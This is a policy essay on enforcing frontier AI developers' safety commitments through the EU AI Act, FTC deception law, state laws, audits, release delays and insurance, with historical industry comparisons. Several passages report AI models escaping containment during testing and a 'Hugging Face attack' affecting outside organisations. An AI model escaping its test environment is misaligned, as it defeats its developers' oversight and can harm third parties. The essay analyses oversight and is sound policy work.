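The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

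In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many hacking incidents there had been, whether the incidents had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company or restricted a model.

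The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. Other parts of the Act support a broad reading, since they require companies to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess risks that arise from development.

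If the companies' defence succeeds, the Act will do little to enforce safety promises about models still in testing. The Hugging Face attack happened at that stage. SB 53 is clearer on this point because it requires frameworks to cover the risks of internal use.

The Commission also has to consider the political consequences, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. That has not always deterred the Commission, which fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act. But its cases can be slow. Christoph notes that its first proceedings under another law, the Digital Services Act, led to no fines within a year. AI companies release new models every few months, so a company might have released several more by the time the Commission fines it for a violation.

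### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special authority over AI safety, but it enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their choices. If a company advertises that outsiders test every model before release and then skips the tests, the FTC could argue that the company deceived people who chose the product because of that promise, even though the promise was voluntary.

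This argument works best for specific promises, such as testing for 30 days, because a general claim to care about safety is very hard to disprove. A company that openly changes its policy is also harder to accuse than one that quietly breaks it. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which could be difficult for a risk threshold that few of them had heard of.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order, which may last 20 years and require outside assessments, and the company faces civil penalties if it breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The threat of a fine is therefore much stronger against a company already under an order.

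The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The 50-page demands covered security failures, safeguards, privacy and promotional material, as Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports. The request for promotional material would fit a deception case, in which the agency has to compare a company's statements with its conduct.

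About two weeks later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies that it did not name. The agency would not confirm whether OpenAI's leaders were among them, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. By early December, the investigation had led to no publicly known complaint or penalty.

Companies may doubt that the FTC would act against the president's wishes. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American industry's leadership than with regulation. Anthropic warned investors that it might face disproportionate scrutiny. Scrutiny gives companies little reason to keep their promises if they believe it depends more on politics than on their conduct. But state officials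 do not answer to the president, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws.

### A reason to promise less

These laws can also discourage companies from making firm promises. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of missing a promised 30-day test this year, and that missing it would cost $30 million in penalties, legal fees and lost trust. That gives the promise an expected cost of $6 million. A promise to carry out "appropriate" tests costs almost nothing, because hardly any conduct would clearly break it. The company will prefer the vague promise unless the firm one earns it more than $6 million in sales or goodwill.

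The incentive to promise little is strongest under the FTC's deception rule, since a company that makes no claims about safety rarely deceives anyone. The two state laws reduce this incentive by listing subjects that every framework must cover and by requiring companies to justify material changes publicly, but they set no minimum level of safety. They also give companies 30 days to publish a change. Read literally, this means a company could weaken one of its rules and act on the weaker version before outsiders found out, though the ban on false statements might prevent some of this. The European Act creates less of this incentive because a company must reduce systemic risks whatever it has promised.

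It is hard to tell whether companies have already responded in this way. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 made frameworks enforceable, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But the company had always reserved the right to change its policy, and a California State Assembly analysis lists it among the bill's supporters. OpenAI added its clause on competitors in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law.

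### A federal law that could replace the state laws

Congress could strengthen the US laws behind AI companies' commitments or remove many of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California has continued to pass new AI laws. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, Governor Newsom signed several AI bills in September 2026, the same month that AI executives in Washington endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation.

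By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A weak federal law could therefore reduce the threat companies face, even though Congress would be regulating the industry for the first time. Wiener has suggested making SB 53 itself the national standard, which would avoid this but add little to what California already requires.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a much stronger federal law. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies. The law would let the government block a dangerous training run, a power neither state law provides. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

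David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics who say this usually mean that established companies want rules that will hurt smaller competitors. Rules that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% from one with $500 million. A size threshold like California's can reduce this problem, and the waiting period would mainly affect frontier companies, including Anthropic. Even so, rules that slowed every developer could preserve the leaders' advantage. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep those companies from writing the tests and thresholds.

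Amodei's support for a law also complicates the theory that the threat of regulation keeps companies to their promises. A company fears a law only if it expects to lose from it. For a company that wants its competitors regulated, *L* in the inequality may be close to zero or negative, so the collective threat gives it little reason to keep its own promises.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although AI does not seem to have decided many races. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Congress can hold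 hearings without either, so companies may have to explain their broken promises to it well before it can pass a law.

The threat could still influence companies because there are so few frontier developers that a failure at one could make a law more likely. Suppose a law would cost one developer $5 billion, and another serious failure at that company would raise the law's chance of passing from 30% to 50%. The failure would then add $1 billion to the company's expected losses from regulation. It would add nothing if the company thinks Trump will veto every bill, or that Congress will pass one whatever happens.

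### The powers in early December 2026

| Law | What triggers it | Who can inspect | Top sanction | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer breaks its own framework, fails to make a required report or makes a false statement about its compliance | No special inspection power, but the attorney general can investigate | $1 million per violation | No publicly known penalty |
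| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No explicit inspection power, but a new office reviews reports | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million for each later one | None, as it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A provider breaches its duties, or its model poses a serious systemic risk | The Commission and experts it appoints | A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal or recall of the model | Formal requests for information since August 2026, but no fines |
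| Federal Trade Commission Act | A company deceives customers or treats them unfairly | The FTC, which can demand documents and testimony | A long-term order, with civil penalties for breaking it | Subpoenas and demands for testimony in October 2026, but no publicly known complaint |

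## What the cases imply for a government backstop for AI

Regulators have hardly used the laws that now back AI companies' commitments, so older industries offer the best evidence of what makes a backstop work. The table compares eight cases, with frontier AI in the last row. "Shared fate" means how much one company's failure would hurt the others.

| Case | Shared fate | Companies | Audits | Channel from auditor to regulator | Top sanction and its use | Regulator's expertise | Outcome |
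|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Strong | 26 utilities in 2010 | Thorough, with inspectors from other plants | Narrow: officials can read reports but not act on them | Closure, used at Peach Bottom | High | Much better reliability, with some serious lapses |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Moderate, mainly through reputation | About 160 members among 1,500 companies | Self-reports | None | Expulsion by the association, unused by 2000 | Officials enforced the law, not the code | No detectable cut in emissions, possibly fewer accidents |
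| European car emissions, 1998–2008 | Weak for any one company | A few large manufacturers | Official laboratory tests | Direct | A new law, passed in 2009 | Tests missed emissions on the road | About 70% of the promised cut |
| EPA Audit Policy | Little | Thousands of plants | Companies' own, plus government inspections | Direct: companies report themselves | Fines and prosecution, in regular use | Moderate to high | Promises kept better where inspections were frequent |
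| Offshore oil before 2010 | Little, until the drilling halt | Many and varied | None required | None | Rig shutdown, but few rules on the riskiest steps | Low | Macondo blowout |
| Offshore oil since 2010 | Stronger | Many and varied | Independent but uneven | Direct | Facility shutdown, used often | Moderate, with shrinking staff | Unclear |
| Airline safety reporting | Moderate | Many airlines | Joint review of employees' reports | Direct: an FAA inspector takes part | Fines and licence suspension, withheld for honest mistakes | High but uneven | Far fewer deaths, with a serious lapse at Southwest |
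| Boeing 737 MAX before 2019 | Little | Two dominant manufacturers | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Direct on paper, but some feared using it | Grounding, used after the second crash | Too low to understand MCAS | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Partial | A handful | Few, with limited access | Auditors under the September accord report to company boards | Small fines in California, withdrawal of a model in the EU, neither used | Limited | Several promises weakened |

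### Conditions that recur

Nuclear power and airline reporting have the best records. In both, people outside a company's management examined its conduct, and a regulator could punish that company alone. Plants under the EPA's Audit Policy faced both conditions where inspectors visited often. Responsible Care had neither at first, because members graded themselves and no official could punish a breach of the code. European governments could measure car makers' progress, but no manufacturer faced a fine until 2012.

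Shared fate seems to matter less than nuclear executives' accounts suggest. Nuclear companies did share a fate. Camacho notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and led Germany to abandon nuclear power. Yet Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO until the NRC closed Peach Bottom. Chemical companies also shared a reputation after Bhopal, and they repaired it without cutting pollution any faster than their competitors. Having few companies in an industry didn't guarantee that self-regulation would work either, as the car makers and Boeing show.

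The evidence on reporting to the regulator is mixed. INPO's system worked with limited reporting to the NRC, probably because the NRC had its own inspectors at every plant. Offshore auditors report directly to the government, but some of their early reports were little more than checklists. Direct reporting therefore matters most when the regulator relies on someone else's audits, and it helps only if those audits find the important problems.

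The sample is too small and selective to prove any of this. Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, but the table has only eight historical cases, most of them American. Researchers have studied these cases in depth largely because something went very well or very badly. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a government that lets a regulator close plants usually gives it expert staff too.

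*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, provides a partial check because most of its cases are different. It compares seven American regimes that protect data or facilities from theft and attack. Those that trusted companies to certify themselves did badly. When health officials began auditing organisations that held medical records, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. A 2019 audit found that defence contractors that had vouched for their own cybersecurity did not consistently apply the required controls.

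The electricity industry's history is especially relevant to AI. Its joint body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, ran voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. The body itself asked Congress for legal powers. In 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress let it penalise companies that broke the standards. Mitch and colleagues also found that regulators used penalties sparingly and usually gave companies a chance to correct problems first. They had too little public data to say which regimes produced the best security.

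Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic about voluntary schemes. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, then make five recommendations to industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. They argue that such schemes can use AI companies' expertise to reduce risks without burdening them excessively. But they chose two industries in which joint bodies had been key to improving safety, so their study is a good way to learn how successful bodies work but cannot show what separates them from bodies like the early Responsible Care.

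### How far AI resembles nuclear power

Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a regulator could get to know each of them well. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. A serious accident at one developer could therefore bring restrictions on all of them, as nuclear executives feared after Three Mile Island.

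But AI developers, unlike nuclear utilities, compete for the same customers, so a company that spends an extra month on testing may lose some of them to a competitor. A company could even gain customers from a competitor's accident.

INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other companies would be hard to copy in AI, because developers keep their training methods secret and would be reluctant to let a competitor's researcher examine them. Inspectors would probably have to come from government or from organisations that do not build frontier models.

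INPO also inspects reactors that change little between visits, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that tests soon become too easy for new models, and that the public can learn little about one version from a certificate for the previous one. They would rather certify a company's processes and monitor the company continuously. Responsible Care's audits had disappointing results, which is a reason for caution about this approach. An AI auditor would need to check both that a company has a testing process and that the process detects dangerous behaviour.

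Nuclear operators also need a licence, which the NRC can suspend. No American law requires a similar licence to train or release an AI model.

### What a fine costs and what a delay costs

The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in less than eleven minutes.

If the government delayed a new model by a week, the company would lose at most about a week's revenue. The loss would usually be much smaller, because the company could keep selling its existing models and some customers would buy the new one later. If the new model would have raised sales by 5%, a week's delay would cost $48 million. The delay would cost more than the fine even if the model raised sales by only about 0.1%.

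With the 5% figure, a company that skips two weeks of promised tests gains $96 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain, and prosecutors would have to prove almost a hundred violations to cancel the gain. If the regulator could delay the company's next release by eight weeks, the delay would cost the company $384 million. The company would then keep its promise if it thought it had at least a 25% chance of being caught and punished.

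Fines can also deter if they rise with revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for this company, or about eleven days' sales. But a fine may come years after the violation, whereas a regulator can delay a release before the model does any harm. The company can end the delay by fixing the problem, as Boeing could with the FAA's limit on production.

A threat to delay new models is also more believable than a threat to close a developer, because customers could keep using the models they already have. If businesses and public services come to depend on AI, a government would be reluctant to shut down the industry, just as Taylor and Wolak thought governments were reluctant to punish all the banks.

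Mitch and colleagues describe a hypothetical regulator with a full range of penalties. It would begin with a plan to correct the problem, typically within 90 days for a moderate fault and 30 days for a critical one. Fines would start at $100,000 for violations such as a late incident report and at $10 million for systemic failures or wilful negligence. The larger fines might grow by $5 million a day. If violations were repeated or severe, the regulator could halt training or deployment until the company had fixed the problem.

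The daily fine would be less than 4% of the example company's $137 million in daily revenue. If total fines were capped at 2% of annual revenue, one of the limits the study suggests, the company could hold out for more than six months before reaching the cap of $1 billion. The power to suspend training or deployment would therefore be the real deterrent for the largest developers.

The government could also abuse such a power, for example by holding back a company's model because the company has offended the president. A law could limit this risk by making the regulator publish its reasons, letting each delay expire unless the regulator renews it, and giving the company a quick appeal to a court.

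### Who audits and what they examine

Under the September accord, each AI company chooses its own auditor. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that letting developers choose their auditors creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who depends on a developer for work has reason to please it. Nguyen and colleagues compare the problem to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

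One remedy is to license auditors. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets a state department approve up to five independent verifiers in a pilot program, according to LawAI, a legal research institute that also published Weil's essay. The verifiers' certificates would help developers defend themselves in court but would not protect them completely.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would go further. It would require developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years to get an annual outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the frameworks and safeguards are adequate. This second check matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

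The bill would also give verifiers a reason to report weaknesses. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence if it had already identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy, and the developer had failed to act. But the bill counts protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, so the government would need to set more concrete tests.

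A stronger remedy would be for the regulator to assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. No developer could then reward a lenient auditor with more work. The regulator would still have to watch for auditors who hoped for jobs at the companies they examined.

Audits also need to cover the whole company, not only its models. INPO examines corporate performance, which the NRC usually leaves alone, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. At Peach Bottom, operators slept in the control room, but the deeper problems were at head office. An AI auditor who tests only finished models could miss weak security around an unreleased model or managers who overrule safety staff.

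### When findings go to government

Judging from INPO and the airlines, publishing every finding immediately would probably make staff less candid and AI audits less informative. But if findings never reach the regulator, a company can ignore them without risk.

A reasonable compromise would be to let companies correct minor problems in private by a fixed deadline. If a company missed the deadline, the auditor would have to tell the regulator. Auditors would immediately report any immediate danger, deliberate violation or attempt to mislead them. The regulator would not punish a company for an honest mistake that the company had reported itself, but could punish it for hiding a mistake or for repeating one after promising to stop. The FAA's exclusions for reckless and deliberate conduct provide a model.

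Nguyen and colleagues add that some findings could be dangerous to publish, such as details of how a model helps with a cyberattack. They suggest publishing general ratings, sharing detailed findings confidentially with the developer, and classifying the most sensitive information.

### Making membership hard to refuse

A voluntary scheme has the least power over companies that don't join. Utilities that leave INPO risk losing their insurance, but oil companies can drill without joining the Center for Offshore Safety.

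Brokers have no such choice, because almost anyone who trades securities for customers in the United States must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can fine or suspend its members and bar them from the business. Thomas proposes that Congress give the Frontier Model Forum similar powers and require every frontier developer to join. A new government agency would have the final say over the Forum's rules and penalties.

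In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body based on FINRA. As Nguyen and colleagues describe the plan, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and become a condition of release in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The gradual start would give the testers time to learn, but the law should set a date for submission to become mandatory. Otherwise developers could keep arguing that the process was not ready, much as oil companies did for 19 years.

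The government could also buy AI only from companies that pass an audit. This would be easier to arrange because it would not need a new law, but a developer with enough private customers could refuse the audit.

### Keeping the regulator's own expertise

The RAND study describes what happens when regulators lack staff. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators enforcing American health privacy rules fell by 30%, and at one point there were only 60, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. The federal programme that approves cloud computing services became so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved. The government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than ten years without an update.

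An AI regulator would find it even harder to keep up, because the companies it oversees can pay far more than the civil service. Fees from developers could fund higher salaries without annual appropriations from Congress. FINRA raises $1.3 billion through fees, almost as much as the SEC's budget. Developers could threaten to withhold the fees, so the law should set the amount. Nguyen and colleagues also want developers to guarantee access to their models, including unreleased ones, for as long as the developers provide funding.

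Government staff should keep testing some models themselves even if outside audits seem to be working. The NRC made the opposite choice when it cut its special inspections in the early 1980s. An AI regulator could repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests and compare the results. This would keep its staff in practice and show whether any auditor was too lenient.

### Insurance as a second check

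*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could do part of the regulator's job. Insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else pays for its accidents, which is called moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by inspecting the company, charging it more for greater risks, leaving it to pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover it. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

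A government backstop is most useful where a company could not pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is $200 million. If it considers only money, it will not spend $500 million a year on safeguards that would eliminate the risk, even though they would prevent twice that much in expected damage.

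Trout therefore recommends that the law require major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together, as nuclear utilities do. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned and that covered nobody else. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

The small size of the policies is a serious limitation. Thomas points out that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected payout on such a policy would be $500,000 a year, so the premium would hardly influence a developer with billions in revenue. Insurers may also not want to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes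 them as withdrawing from AI risks.

An insurance mandate could still work if a developer could not operate without insurance, because an insurer's refusal would then be like suspending a licence. But that would give a private company great power over developers, and the government would have to make sure the insurer used it well. Insurance is therefore more promising as an addition to a regulator than as a replacement for one, which is how it works in nuclear power.

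### Objections and replies

Critics say voluntary standards delay better laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers have retreated from their safety commitments, and that government should therefore set mandatory standards. The offshore oil and European car cases support this view, since companies in both industries gained years of delay in return for promises nobody could enforce. A legislature can reduce the risk of delay by passing the stricter rule at the start and suspending it while companies meet specified targets. If they fail, the rule takes effect without another vote, so companies have less reason to doubt the threat than European car makers did.

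Another concern is that large developers will write rules that hurt smaller competitors. They are trying to influence the rules. OpenAI published a plan for a federal law in June 2026, the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to develop, so the cost of complying with safety rules would add little to the barriers facing new companies.

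That reply is convincing for the largest companies but less so for newcomers. A start-up that had spent $1 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would need yearly audits under the FRONTIER Act. If each audit cost $5 million, it would take a quarter of the start-up's average annual revenue but only 1.5% of its annual AI spending. A company funded by investors could probably bear that cost. Rules that favour one technical method could do more damage, so an independent regulator should have to approve any rules after hearing from smaller developers.

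Competition law is a more immediate obstacle, since a court could treat joint penalties or agreements to delay releases as an illegal boycott or cartel. Thomas argues that FINRA can coordinate standards among competing brokers because Congress created the system and the SEC supervises it. Congress could give an AI body a similar exemption, limited to safety standards and penalties that the regulator approves. The exemption should not cover prices, and it should cover release dates only when a particular safety test requires a delay. Without this exemption, developers could still let the regulator or an insurer impose the penalties.

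The most serious objection to a backstop is that the government may step in only after a company has failed, when the harm could be irreversible. Nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil all tightened their rules after deaths or near-disasters. An AI regulator can avoid some of this by acting when a company fails an audit or skips a test, rather than waiting for an accident.

Tests will make mistakes, however. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It will catch 8 dangerous models, miss 2, and flag about 50 safe ones. Only about one in seven flagged models would be dangerous, so a short delay for further testing would be easier to justify than a ban. The two dangerous models that pass are a reason to keep monitoring models after release.

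Testing before release would also come too late for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. To prevent such accidents, a regulator would need the power to examine how developers train and test their models, and to halt that work if their safeguards are inadequate.
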